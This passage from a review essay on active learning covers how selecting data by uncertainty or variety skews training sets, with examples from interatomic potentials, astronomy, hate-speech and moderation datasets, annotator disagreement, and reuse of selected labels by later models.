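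In other cases the problem seems to be the committee itself. Varga-Umbrich, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active Learning of MLIPs*, studied structures along chemical reaction paths. They used committees of three potentials that started from the same pretrained model and differed mainly in the order of their training data. The correlation between disagreement and error was weak in every pool and changed from round to round. Potentials that start from the same model may make the same mistakes, and so agree when they are wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because committees trained from scratch with different starting weights gave similar results. Three members may also be too few for a reliable measure.

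### Fewer large errors

Even a perfect measure of uncertainty might not reduce the average error much. Annevelink and Viswanathan tested this on simulated lithium by including an ideal method that selected structures by their true error. The average error on the structures from the simulation looked nearly the same for every method, including this one and random choice. However, the ideal method had the fewest structures beyond the cutoff for unusual cases, random choice had the most, and the realistic uncertainty measures fell in between.

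Selection therefore looks more or less useful depending on how researchers average the errors. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more influence. Errors of 3, 3, 3 and 3 have an MAE and an RMSE of 3. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 9 also have an MAE of 3, but their RMSE is about 4.6.

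Varga-Umbrich and colleagues used both measures in a larger trial on three collections of reaction structures. Each run began with 50 labels and added 150 per round for 20 rounds. The table shows how many fewer rounds each method needed than random choice to reach the same error, averaged over the three collections. A minus sign means the method needed more rounds.

| Measure | Committee disagreement on energy | Features of a pretrained model |
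|---|---|---|
| Energy, RMSE | 5.1% | 38.1% |
| Force, RMSE | 13.3% | 28.3% |
| Energy, MAE | −13.3% | 27.2% |
| Force, MAE | −1.7% | 8.3% |

The committee was somewhat better than random choice on RMSE, which emphasizes large errors, and worse on the plain average error. The method in the last column also gained more on RMSE. Varga-Umbrich and colleagues take this as a sign that active learning mainly reduces the largest errors. Results varied a lot between collections. For energy RMSE, the committee needed 23.5% more rounds than random choice on one collection and 27.8% fewer on another. Each experiment had only two repetitions.

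The more successful method uses a single pretrained potential and no committee. It treats two structures as similar if small changes to the model's parameters would affect their predicted energies in similar ways, because a label for one should then teach the model about the other. One version calculates how much uncertainty remains about a structure after the existing labels. With a single labeled structure, and ignoring a small correction, that is

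remaining uncertainty = 1 − s²

where s is the similarity between the two. A structure with a similarity of 0.9 has a remaining uncertainty of 0.19, and one with a similarity of 0.1 has 0.99.

On varied pools, this version can pick too many isolated, unusual structures, much as uncertainty methods picked collective outliers in visual question answering. For the larger trial, the researchers therefore used a version that looks for large groups of structures far from any labeled one. That version is designed to cover the pool as well as to find unfamiliar structures, so its success only partly supports uncertainty sampling.

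Pretraining also made the uncertainty more accurate. In a separate test, the researchers used similarities from the pretrained model's internal features to calculate ranges that should contain the true energy 90% of the time. The ranges contained it 88% of the time, compared with 64% for an untrained network of the same type. In a follow-up, *Force-Aware Neural Tangent Kernels for Scalable and Robust Active Learning of MLIPS* (2026), selection with a pretrained model also held up on a deliberately skewed pool, while committee results varied more.

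### Why selection helped with reactions more than with water

In a smaller trial, Varga-Umbrich and colleagues built three pools from five reactions each and added five structures per round. Selecting structures by a committee's disagreement about forces gave a final force error of 68 meV/Å, compared with 112 for random choice, but a higher energy error, at 8.0 meV against 6.3. Selecting by disagreement about energies gave lower final errors than random choice for both forces and energies, at 83 meV/Å and 3.5 meV, although its force errors were slightly worse over the whole run. The best method based on the pretrained model reached 40 meV/Å and 2.8 meV.

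These gains are much larger than those in the water study, and imbalance in the pools may be the reason. The reactions contributed unequal numbers of structures to each pool, while the test set contained 35 from every reaction. A model trained on a random sample therefore learned from imbalanced data but was tested on balanced data. In the water study, the pool and the test set came from the same simulation, so a random sample already had the right proportions. The imbalance in the reaction pools came from the original data, not from active learning.

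Labeling at regular intervals can also miss important structures in a long simulation. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a simulation of lithium at its melting temperature by Podryabinkin and Shapeev, who ran a DFT calculation whenever a structure's features fell outside the range covered by the training data. Shapeev also co-wrote the review. With about 50 extra calculations, the simulation ran without failing. When a structure was added every 100 steps instead, the simulation still broke down despite 1,500 extra calculations. The range-based rule measures how far the model has to extrapolate rather than how much a committee of models disagrees.

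When ordinary structures matter too, a mixed training set can reduce the harm from the skew. In *Dataset-aware entropy-maximized active learning for machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Wang, Rao and Zhu (2026) generated and selected structures for variety, without using a model's uncertainty. Training on 800 of these structures of carbon, silicon or salt gave an average energy error between a tenth and a third of that from random simulation data, as long as the test structures resembled the training ones.

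On a separate test set of mostly ordinary structures, models trained on the varied set predicted forces and stresses for carbon less accurately than models trained on random data, probably because the varied set contained too many distorted structures, as in the water study. Replacing a fifth of the set with ordinary structures eliminated this disadvantage and kept the gain in energy accuracy, with no additional DFT calculations. Selecting for variety can therefore skew a dataset in the same way as selecting by uncertainty, and including a modest share of ordinary cases may be enough to offset the skew.

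### Repairing a dataset that was already skewed

Scientific datasets are often unrepresentative before anyone applies active learning. Crystal databases favor materials that chemists already know or can calculate easily, and they contain few crystals with low symmetry. *A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science* describes how Zhang and colleagues chose crystals that would add the most structural information. This improved the coverage of less symmetric crystals, and models trained on the selection did better than models trained on random samples. The selection method required no model or uncertainty estimate. According to the review, active learning can also reinforce an existing skew if researchers don't identify it at the start.

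Astronomers face a similar problem with variable stars, whose brightness changes over time. The stars with known types come mostly from older surveys of bright, nearby objects, while newer surveys reach fainter and more distant ones. Joseph Richards and colleagues tried to close this gap in their 2012 paper *Active Learning to Overcome Sample Selection Bias*. Their program selected stars for astronomers to classify, choosing those whose labels would most improve its predictions for the new survey. In a test on well-studied stars, this lowered the error rate by 3.4 percentage points, to at least 3 points below the rate achieved by reweighting the old labels. This fits the earlier point that reweighting can't make up for kinds of cases that have no labels.

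They then applied the method to a real survey. After a few rounds, the classifier's agreement with an existing catalog rose from 65.5% to 79.5%. This compares the classifier before and after it received new labels, so some of the gain may come from having any labels from the new survey, however they were chosen.

Volunteers labeling galaxy images also disagree. In the 2019 *Galaxy Zoo* study, the labels were votes by volunteers, who often differ on whether a galaxy has a feature such as a central bar. The model therefore predicted how the votes would split, and BALD chose which galaxies to label. In simulations with existing votes, this method needed up to 35–60% fewer labeled galaxies than random choice, depending on the feature. Predicting the disagreement may have helped because a galaxy that reliably splits the vote then no longer counts as one the model has failed to learn.

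## Content moderation: what does searching for rare posts do to the data?

Moderation data differ from chemical data because harmful posts are rare and two moderators can read the same post and reach opposite conclusions. In most trials, active learning finds many more harmful posts than random selection does for the same number of labels, and it usually produces a better classifier. But it can also collect too many similar posts, neglect abuse aimed at some groups, and send annotators more of the posts they disagree about.

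### Three streams at OpenAI

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2023) describes the moderation system that OpenAI built in 2022. Its classifier covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, as well as three severe subtypes, including hate that threatens violence. Some of these were extremely rare. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% were hateful threats, so 10,000 random prompts would contain about four involving self-harm and two hateful threats.

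Little public data existed for self-harm and graphic violence, so the engineers had GPT-3 write the first examples, using templates filled with random details such as who the narrator was and when the events took place.

After that, they chose real text for labeling. In each round, they drew a large random sample of what customers had sent, masked personal information and scored every text with the latest classifier. Three streams then picked texts in parallel:

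- The random stream picked texts regardless of score.
- The high-score stream picked at random from texts that scored above a threshold in some category.
- The uncertain stream picked texts that scored closest to 0.5.

The engineers merged the streams and weighted each group of texts by the square root of its size to limit the influence of any one kind of text. A group 100 times as large as another got only 10 times the weight.

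The high-score stream can select a harmless text that the classifier scored 0.95, and an annotator can then correct the mistake. But only the random stream can select a threat that the classifier scored 0.02, and a small random stream will usually miss texts that rare.

Some subtypes still had very few harmful examples after several rounds, so the engineers went back to generated text. This time they gave a language model real examples to imitate and had people label the results.

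### Twenty times as many threats

To test the selection, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labeled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round, the classifier scored 500,000 texts, and they used the three streams to choose about 2,000 for labeling. They then repeated the process, choosing texts at random. The table shows how much of the selected text was in each category.

| Category | Random | Three streams | Ratio |
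|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |
| Any harmful category | 3.4% | about 40% | 12 |

At these rates, 6,000 labeled posts would include about two hateful threats if chosen at random and about 40 if chosen by the three streams. The classifier also improved more with the three streams than with random selection in every category, and up to ten times as much in rare ones.

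Both versions drew on the same customer traffic, so the selection rules caused the surplus of harmful text, as intended. The trial doesn't show how much the uncertain stream contributed, because it tested all three streams together and the high-score stream would have supplied plenty of harmful text by itself.

Training on data that are 40% harmful doesn't necessarily make a classifier flag too much. The streams selected texts before anyone knew the labels, so a flexible enough classifier can still learn the right probability for each text, as in the example of the scan-reading times. But estimating how common harmful text is from the selected data requires a correction.

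Annotators also see more harmful material per hour. A batch of 2,000 texts would contain about 800 harmful ones instead of 68. Annotators would have to read about 23,500 randomly chosen texts to find 800 harmful ones, so selection reduces the total reading but makes each hour of it more unpleasant.

### Harmless phrases that scored as hateful

Early versions of the classifier labeled the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence, which Markov and colleagues attribute to bias common in training data. To teach the classifier that neither a group's name nor an insulting adjective is hateful by itself, they wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in either a group of people or an object, such as "black blanket". Adding 69,000 of these examples to public data raised the classifier's score for detecting hate from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Also adding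 60,000 labeled texts from real traffic raised it to 0.843.

The classifier could also score "all immigrants." as hateful. Markov and colleagues say this is "possibly because" 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase were hateful. Those examples came from HateCheck, a public set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers. The "#" symbol was a third false cue, which they trace to academic datasets with many hateful tweets.

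None of these explanations involves uncertainty sampling, and no experiment tested whether selection reduced the errors or made them worse. Either is possible. The uncertain stream would skip "black women." because its score was far from 0.5, but the high-score stream would tend to pick harmless texts containing the phrase, and their labels would correct the classifier. However, if most harmless mentions of a group score low, the high-score stream will mainly collect hateful ones, which could strengthen the classifier's link between the group's name and hate.

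The engineers looked for false cues by deleting words from each training text until the classifier's score fell below 0.8. On average, this cut the text from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the fragments that mattered most were unsafe, and the rest revealed problems such as a reliance on periods. People also tried to fool the classifier before each release. Both checks can find confident mistakes because they don't depend on the classifier being unsure.

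### Choosing likely posts or uncertain ones

*TAR on Social Media* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) tests the high-score and uncertain rules separately, with a method lawyers use to find relevant documents in large collections. The test data were 115,737 comments by Wikipedia editors, some of them personal attacks, and 61,232 exchanges from the question-and-answer site ASKfm, some of which involved bullying.

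Their measure was the number of posts people must read to find 80% of those in a category. This number includes the posts labeled for training and any others people must read from the top of the classifier's final ranking. The table gives averages over all categories and 20 runs, with 100 posts added per round.

| Posts labeled for training | ASKfm: random | ASKfm: highest score | ASKfm: most uncertain | Wikipedia: random | Wikipedia: highest score | Wikipedia: most uncertain |
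|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 202 | 47,700 | 49,800 | 50,300 | 52,900 | 60,800 | 52,200 |
| 2,002 | 45,100 | 38,200 | 37,900 | 47,800 | 46,700 | 29,400 |
| 8,002 | 42,400 | 30,700 | 30,400 | 47,100 | 25,900 | 21,100 |

With 8,002 labels, uncertainty sampling reduced the reading by 28% on ASKfm and 55% on Wikipedia, compared with training on random posts. With 202 labels, active selection was mostly no better than random choice and sometimes worse. Each run started from one post in the category and one outside it, so the early scores probably meant little.

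Whether the two active rules differ depends on how rare the category is. About 13% of the Wikipedia comments were attacks of some kind. The classifier soon recognized obvious attacks, but the high-score rule kept picking more of them. Uncertainty sampling wasted fewer labels on them and did much better. In categories that made up less than 2% of posts, even the highest scores were not very high, so the two rules behaved alike.

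Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, found the opposite order. In their simulation on 4,725 tweets, picking the tweets most likely to be hateful worked better than picking the most uncertain, and both beat random choice. The first method was almost certain to find more hateful tweets, since it selects for them, but it is less clear why it also produced better classifications. Their collection was much smaller than the other two, and they retrained the classifier after every label.

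Active learning found about 80% of the hateful tweets with half of the labels, whereas random choice should find about half. But the tweets had already passed through an earlier round of selection, so this result doesn't measure how well active learning finds hateful tweets in ordinary Twitter traffic.

### Hate without the usual words

Rahman and colleagues worked mainly on that earlier selection. Fewer than 3% of tweets are hateful, so researchers had often collected only tweets containing words from a list of slurs. This finds hateful tweets with little effort, but it misses those that contain none of the listed words.

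Rahman and colleagues instead trained five types of classifier on each of five older datasets and applied them to a large random sample of tweets. At first they labeled only the highest-scoring tweets, but these contained fewer kinds of hate than occur online. They then labeled a random sample of all tweets that any classifier scored above a lower threshold, which widened the range again. OpenAI's high-score stream also picked at random from items scoring above a threshold.

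In the final dataset, 14.1% of the tweets were hateful. For every 100 hateful tweets that contained a word from the word list, it had 14.6 that didn't. The best earlier dataset, which combined a word list with random tweets, had 10.4, and datasets built only from word lists had none.

Classifiers still performed poorly on the less obvious tweets. One based on the language model BERT had an F1 score of 48% for hateful tweets with a listed word and 27% for those without. The second figure is rough because the test set had only 15 hateful tweets without a listed word. The method may also have missed kinds of hate that were absent from the older datasets, since those tweets would be unlikely to score above the threshold.

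### Larger gains when abuse is rarer

If selection helps mainly by finding rare posts, it should help more as harmful posts become rarer. Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022) tested this in *Is More Data Better?*. They built pools of 20,000 posts from one collection of Wikipedia comments and one of tweets, with abusive posts making up 50%, 10% or 5% of each pool. A small pretrained language model started with 20 labeled posts and selected up to 2,000 by least confidence. The table compares its best F1 score at any point during selection with its score after training on the whole pool. F1 is the average of the scores for abusive and harmless posts.

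| Abusive posts in pool | Wikipedia: selected | Wikipedia: whole pool | Tweets: selected | Tweets: whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.938 | 0.939 |
| 10% | 0.866 | 0.859 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| 5% | 0.855 | 0.807 | 0.856 | 0.844 |

When 5% of posts were abusive, training on a selected tenth or less of the labeled posts gave a better classifier than training on all of them. Using the best score reached during labeling favors the selected data slightly, but probably not enough to explain the 5-point gain on Wikipedia. In every pool, selected posts also gave a better classifier than the same number of random posts, usually by a wider margin when abuse was rarer.

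The selected posts drifted toward an even split between abusive and harmless, while the random ones kept the pool's proportions, so the selection rule caused the skew. The skew seems to have helped. The drift occurs because, if the classifier's probabilities are about right, roughly half of the posts that score near 0.5 are abusive, however rare abuse is in the pool.

Kirk and colleagues also trained classifiers on the Wikipedia comments and tested them on the tweets, and vice versa. The advantage over random choice was even larger in these tests, so the classifiers had learned more than the quirks of one dataset. But both datasets contain mostly explicit abuse, partly because their compilers searched for banned comments or particular words. The results therefore can't show how well the method finds subtle abuse.

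### A pool that a language model has already filtered

The opposite case is a pool where the target is no longer rare. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) looked for hostility toward immigrants in 277,902 German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts. A language model first discarded comments unrelated to immigration, leaving 25,974. Crowd workers labeled 5,000 of these, a sample the researchers had enriched with comments that another model classified as hostile.

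The simulation began with 30 labels and added 50 in each of ten rounds. None of the four selection methods, two based on uncertainty and two on variety, reliably beat random choice. When people supplied the labels, entropy had a small edge over random choice, with an average F1 score over the rounds of 0.658 against 0.647.

The filter had already made hostile comments much easier to find. GPT-5.2 later labeled 5,651 comments, or 22% of the filtered pool, as hostile. If the filter missed no hostile comments, they made up about 2% of the original collection. A random sample of 500 would then contain about 10 hostile comments before filtering and about 110 after it. Hakimi and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to unfiltered pools, and Kirk and colleagues' results give good reason to think it wouldn't.

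Filtering also selects data, since a discarded comment has no chance of being labeled. As a check, the researchers had GPT-5.2 read 500 discarded comments, and it judged none to be about immigration. But finding none in 500 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or roughly 1,500 of the discarded comments. The check also relied on another language model, which might miss the same coded language as the filter.

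Cheap labels from language models make selection less necessary. GPT-5.2 labeled the entire filtered pool for $28, while 3,800 human labels cost $316. Training on GPT-5.2's labels gave a better classifier with three of the four language models tested. In one case, the F1 score was 0.771 instead of 0.726.

GPT-5.2 labeled a larger share of comments about border control as hostile than people did, by 49 percentage points. Classifiers trained on its labels were also more confident when wrong. Between 11% and 30% of their errors had a confidence above 0.9, compared with 2–14% for classifiers trained on human labels. Moderators who review only the posts a classifier is unsure about will therefore miss more of its errors if it was trained on GPT-5.2's labels.

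### Google's boundary cases

The largest reported reduction in training data comes from advertising. According to PPC Land's *Google deploys Gemini AI to combat ad fraud with 40% reduction*, Google's ad safety team needed 10,000 times less training data to identify advertisements that break its policies. Google Research announced the result in a 2025 post, *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*.

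Fewer than 1% of the ads Google shows are clickbait. According to passages quoted on the forum Hacker News, the team grouped ads labeled clickbait into clusters, did the same for ads labeled benign, and looked for places where the two kinds of cluster overlapped. These overlaps contain similar ads with opposite labels, so they are a good place to look for the boundary between the two classes.

This method finds borderline cases differently from picking scores near 0.5, but it has the same weakness. A type of clickbait that is consistently labeled benign in the first pass creates no overlap, so nobody examines it. The 10,000-fold figure also can't be attributed to selection alone, because the post's title emphasizes high-quality labels. Separating the two effects would require a random sample labeled with equal care.

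### Hate aimed at different groups

A dataset can contain plenty of hate speech but very little aimed at some groups. Hassan and Alikhani (2023), in *D-CALM*, studied this by training a classifier to identify the group under attack in a public collection of 5,000 hateful texts. They started with labels for 50 randomly chosen texts and added 50 more labels per round.

After one round, picking the most uncertain texts yielded, on average, more than 25 texts about Jews and fewer than five about people of color. Random selection also found few texts about people of color or disabled people, so the shortage came partly from the pool. But the uncertainty ranking made the sample more lopsided by concentrating on one group. Hassan and Alikhani warn that a classifier can become "confidently wrong" about some texts, as in the four-group example.

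Their remedy divides the pool into ten clusters and estimates the classifier's error rate in each from a separate labeled set. Each cluster then receives labels in proportion to its error rate:

labels for cluster i = batch size × (error rate in cluster i) / (sum of the error rates)

If a batch of 50 labels were divided between two clusters with error rates of 10% and 40%, the clusters would get 10 and 40 labels. The method then splits each cluster into as many parts as it has labels and picks the most uncertain text from each part, so the batch can't consist entirely of near copies.

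This method doubled the number of texts about people of color compared with plain uncertainty sampling, and doubled the number about disabled people compared with random selection. Errors on both groups fell considerably. Across eight text datasets and five labeling budgets, a BERT classifier did better with this method than with random selection in 33 of 40 comparisons, and better than with plain uncertainty sampling in 32.

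Estimating the error rates for the hate speech data required about 500 labeled texts, more than the 100 to 300 used for training. If a group is missing from those 500 texts, the method can't measure errors on it or use them to decide to label more of its texts. Like Dasgupta and Hsu's method, this one can also waste labels on clusters whose texts are ambiguous.

### Posts that divide annotators

If half of all annotators would call a certain kind of joke hateful, the best possible prediction for it is 0.5, and more training data can't reduce the uncertainty. As the classifier improves, it becomes more certain about other posts, so posts that divide people make up a growing share of those it scores near 0.5.

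The table shows what this does to the labels, assuming that annotators judge independently.

| Annotators who would call the post hateful | Chance that two annotators agree | Chance that a majority of three says "hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 68% | 10% |
| 40% | 52% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Most posts in a random sample are like those in the first row, where one annotator is usually enough. Uncertainty sampling selects more posts like those in the bottom rows, where a second panel of three annotators could easily reverse the first panel's decision.

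*Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that, in a single sample, experts disagreed more about cases selected because its models disagreed about them. Pairs of annotators agreed on 56–69% of TikTok comments about the most contested topics and on over 90% of those about clear topics.

However, a classifier's uncertainty only loosely matches people's disagreement. One TikTok comment said that "we take people as they are and not as they should be", followed by "Leitkultur", a German term for a dominant culture that newcomers should adopt. An emoji marked the comment as sarcastic, but it could be mocking either tolerance or the demand to assimilate. Classifiers trained on labels from people and from two language models all chose the same reading, with confidence between 0.88 and 0.94. Uncertainty sampling would probably have skipped this ambiguous comment.

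Low agreement can also partly reflect how researchers measure it. In Rahman and colleagues' data, pairs of annotators agreed on 72% of tweets on average. Fleiss' kappa, a common statistic, is only 0.16 for these labels, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, is 0.58. They differ because chance agreement is estimated at about 67% for kappa and 33% for AC1. When most tweets are harmless, kappa counts much of the agreement as chance.

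Clearer questions can remove some of the disagreement. When Hakimi and colleagues asked annotators in a pilot whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, agreement was 0.175 on a kappa-like scale. They then asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively, and agreement on the final label rose to between 0.43 and 0.49. OpenAI held regular meetings about borderline texts and rewrote its instructions accordingly. Better instructions may therefore reduce uncertainty that looks irreducible.

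### What a majority vote hides

Some disagreement remains because people have different values and experiences. Most projects settle it by majority vote, so a 2–1 split and a unanimous vote produce the same label.

Suppose 20% of annotators belong to the group that a post targets, and all of them find it hateful. A quarter of the others agree, so 40% of all annotators would call it hateful. A majority of three randomly chosen annotators will call it harmless about 65% of the time. With nine annotators, that rises to about 73%. A larger panel matches the majority view more often, but it makes the targeted group's view less likely to appear in the label.

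Markov and colleagues warn about this effect and cite a 2016 study by Zeerak Waseem, in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about hate speech. The choice of annotators matters even when labels aren't decided by vote. Hakimi and colleagues' six annotators were predominantly white and all lived in Germany, and the researchers note that a more diverse panel might have judged contested topics differently.

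A majority label can still be a reasonable standard for many posts. An outside expert who labeled 120 of the TikTok comments agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous. Hakimi and colleagues also scored their classifiers against probabilities estimated from the individual votes, and the comparison between human and GPT-5.2 labels gave the same result.

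Projects can keep this information by storing each annotator's vote. Markov and colleagues describe work by Davani and colleagues (2021), who trained a model on the separate votes. It did as well as or better than similar methods using combined labels, and its uncertainty tracked real disagreement between annotators. With such a model, a platform could send unfamiliar posts for labeling and refer posts that people consistently disagree about to its policy team.

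## Can a later model reuse labels that an earlier model chose?

Labels often outlast the model that chose them, called the acquisition model. A different model that later trains on those labels is called a successor model. A hospital may pay for 1,000 labeled scans this year and replace its network two years from now, but it will keep the labels. Those labels cover the scans the old network was uncertain about, and the new network may need to learn from different ones. A company that retrains a reward model on old preference pairs takes the same risk.

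Some projects can't avoid the mismatch. As Frickenstein, Thoma and colleagues (2024) explain in *Back to the Future*, carmakers need road images to train their next generation of software, but the cars that collect the images still run the previous generation.

### Every pairing of three text models

Lowell and colleagues ran the best-known test in 2018, before pretrained language models were standard. They used four text datasets: movie reviews, product reviews, sentences that are either objective or subjective, and TREC, a set of questions sorted into six types. The three models were a support vector machine (SVM) based on word counts, a convolutional network (CNN) that detects short phrases, and an LSTM, a network that reads words in order. Each served both as an acquisition model, which selects the texts to label, and as a successor, which is trained on them. The researchers trained each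 successor on every acquisition model's selections and compared it with a baseline trained on randomly selected texts. They averaged ten runs, and every model in a run started from the same random sample.

The table shows accuracy on movie reviews with 20% of the pool labeled, or about 1,700 reviews, using uncertainty sampling.

| Successor | Random | SVM's choice | CNN's choice | LSTM's choice |
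|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 68.2% | 69.0% | 69.4% | 68.9% |
| CNN | 69.4% | 69.1% | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| LSTM | 67.2% | 65.1% | 65.8% | 67.0% |

The LSTM did 2.1 points worse when trained on reviews the SVM chose than on random reviews. It also did 0.2 points worse than random with reviews it chose itself, so the change of model accounts for the other 1.9 points. But the SVM did slightly better with the CNN's choices than with its own.

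Across all four datasets and three selection methods (uncertainty sampling, committees and BALD), models trained on another model's choices beat random selection in only 37.5% of comparisons, compared with 60.9% for models trained on their own choices. With uncertainty sampling, the LSTM benefited from another model's choices in 2 of 16 comparisons, and the SVM and CNN in 9 of 16 each. These counts treat a gain of 0.1 points the same as a gain of several points, so they are only a rough guide.

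Some of the failures probably come more from a bad acquisition model than from a mismatch between the acquisition model and the later one. On product reviews, replacing random choice with selection by a committee of LSTMs lowered the CNN's accuracy from 74.1% to 65.2% and the SVM's from 73.6% to 65.7%. But the LSTM's own accuracy also fell, from 68.0% to 65.4%. The first LSTMs had only about 75 labels to learn from, which may have been too few to make their disagreement informative.

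The results were much better for named entity recognition, the task of marking names of people, places and organizations in a text. Lowell and colleagues trained a neural network on sentences chosen by a conditional random field (CRF), an older statistical model that labels the words of a sentence jointly. On OntoNotes, a collection of news and other texts, the network trained on 10% of the pool had an F1 score of 82.6 with randomly chosen sentences and 83.1 with sentences chosen by either the CRF or the network itself. Across two datasets, using another model's choices beat random selection in 15 of 16 comparisons and tied in the other. One likely reason is that most words aren't names, so sentences with unfamiliar names are useful to almost any model, even if the models disagree about which names are hardest.

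### Similar models are not always good partners

Reuse had looked more promising in earlier work. Tomanek and Morik (2011), in *Inspecting Sample Reusability for Active Learning*, paired four simple classifiers on five general datasets and five taggers on two collections of text with marked names. Their score compares a successor's gain from another model's choices with its gain from its own:

reuse = (A_other − A_random) / (A_own − A_random) − 1

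Here A is average performance over the middle part of the labeling process. If a successor averages 80% on random data, 84% on data it chose itself and 83% on data another model chose, the score is (83 − 80)/(84 − 80) − 1, or −0.25. A score of 0 means that the other model's choices worked as well as the successor's own, and −1 means that they worked no better than random data.

On the general datasets, 45 of 60 pairings beat random selection, and 8 of the 15 failures came from a single dataset. On the name-marking task, 36 of 40 pairings beat random selection, and all four failures had naive Bayes as the successor. In 14 of the 100 pairings, the other model's choices were at least as good as the successor's own.

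Reuse did not work best between models that rank cases similarly by uncertainty, although Tomanek and Morik had expected it to. On the five general datasets, the correlation between this similarity and the reuse score ranged from −0.47 to 0.07. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't account for reuse that works in only one. On one dataset, a decision tree learned more from the choices of naive Bayes than from its own (a score of 0.48), while naive Bayes did worse on the tree's choices than on random data (−2.13). The size of such negative scores can be misleading, because the score's denominator is close to zero when a model's own choices barely beat random data.

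*On the reusability of samples in active learning* gives one reason why direction matters. Suppose points on a line form four clusters labeled +, −, + and −, and each of the outer two holds 1% of the data. The acquisition model can draw only one boundary, so it does best by separating the two large middle clusters, and it requests labels there. A more flexible successor could also classify the outer clusters correctly, but it needs labels from them. A random sample of 500 would include about ten points from those clusters. In a simulation of this kind, when there were few labels, the flexible successor did worse when trained on the simple model's choices than on random ones.

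This happened even though every point had some chance of selection and the researchers weighted the labels accordingly. Weights restore the proportions of the clusters, but they don't add examples from a cluster with too few. The paper argues that reuse can be guaranteed on every dataset only if the two models are nearly identical. Reuse can still work on many datasets without that guarantee. On one set of Arabic handwriting, for example, a simple linear model chose data that helped a more flexible model trained later.

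### Models that share their pretraining

Pretrained language models learn from similar text before they see any labels, so they may find the same cases difficult. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on four text datasets. Each run labeled 1,500 texts, 50 at a time, and the researchers repeated every setup with 20 starting samples.

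They compared entropy with core-set, which picks texts unlike the ones already labeled, and BADGE, which combines uncertainty with variety. The table counts the setups in which the selected data were significantly better than randomly chosen data, not significantly different, or significantly worse.

| Data | Whole run: better / similar / worse | After the first 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's choice, entropy | 10 / 3 / 11 | 19 / 2 / 3 |
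| Another model's choice, core-set | 10 / 10 / 4 | 16 / 6 / 2 |
| Another model's choice, BADGE | 20 / 2 / 2 | 21 / 3 / 0 |
| Model's own choice, all methods | 25 / 9 / 2 | 33 / 2 / 1 |

Over the whole run, another model's choices beat random selection in 40 of 72 setups and did worse in 17. After the first 500 labels, they beat it in 56 and did worse in only 5. A model's own choices still helped more often than another model's.

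To find out why, Jelenić and colleagues measured how differently two models select:

mismatch = (1/T) Σ_t (1/|B_t|) · min Σ_i d(a_i, b_i)

In each round t, they match every text a in one model's batch with a text b in the other's so that the total distance d is as small as possible. They divide this total by the batch size |B_t| and average the result over the T rounds. Two batches with no texts in common can therefore have a low mismatch if their texts are similar.

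Lower mismatch was weakly correlated with better reuse on every dataset (−0.11 to −0.38). The selection method significantly affected mismatch, but the pair of models did not. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that selecting by entropy concentrates on one small stretch of the boundary between classes at a time. Two models may start on different stretches but end up with similar datasets, which would explain why reuse improved with more labels.

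The number of labels also helps reconcile this study with Lowell's, because both used TREC. Lowell and colleagues found that none of the 16 transfers on that dataset beat random selection with about 480 labels, but 8 did with about 950. Jelenić and colleagues found a benefit in 7 of 18 TREC transfers over the whole run, and in 16 of 18 after the first 500 labels.

Both studies also used the dataset of objective and subjective sentences. On it, reusing labels chosen by another model beat using randomly chosen ones in 19 of Lowell and colleagues' 32 comparisons and in all 18 of Jelenić and colleagues'. Shared pretraining may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different selection methods and ways of counting.

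### Small models that choose for large ones

Running a large model over the whole pool after every batch is slow, and annotators have to wait for it. In *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022), Tsvigun, Shelmanov and colleagues had smaller models choose the data instead. BERT performed as well on data chosen by DistilBERT, a compressed model trained to imitate it, as on data it chose itself. ELECTRA's performance fell noticeably when DistilBERT chose its data. It fell by a similar amount when full-size BERT chose, so DistilBERT's small size wasn't the main problem.

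Their remedy adds labels that no person has to provide:

1. DistilBERT selects the cases, and people label them.
2. Engineers train BERT on these labels and have it label the rest of the pool.
3. A filter removes the labels that look most likely to be wrong.
4. ELECTRA trains on the human labels and the remaining automatic ones.

This largely removed the loss, perhaps because ELECTRA then learned from most of the pool instead of only the skewed selection. Tsvigun and colleagues warn that it can backfire if the labeling model is much weaker than the successor. ELECTRA could also learn BERT's mistakes if BERT confidently mislabels a type of case that DistilBERT never selected, because the filter may let those labels through.

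The computing time for 15 rounds on a news dataset fell from about 4.2 hours to 1.5 with a second shortcut, which mostly rescored only the texts that had recently looked uncertain.

*σTransfer* (2026) supports the idea that size matters little within one family of models. It scales networks so that their uncertainty stays comparable as they get wider. When one network chose which news stories to label for another 16 times as wide, the wider network's accuracy was only 0.14 percentage points lower than with its own choices. However, a model's own choices aren't always a good benchmark. In the paper's test on handwritten digits with a conventional setup, the large network's own choices did worse than random ones.

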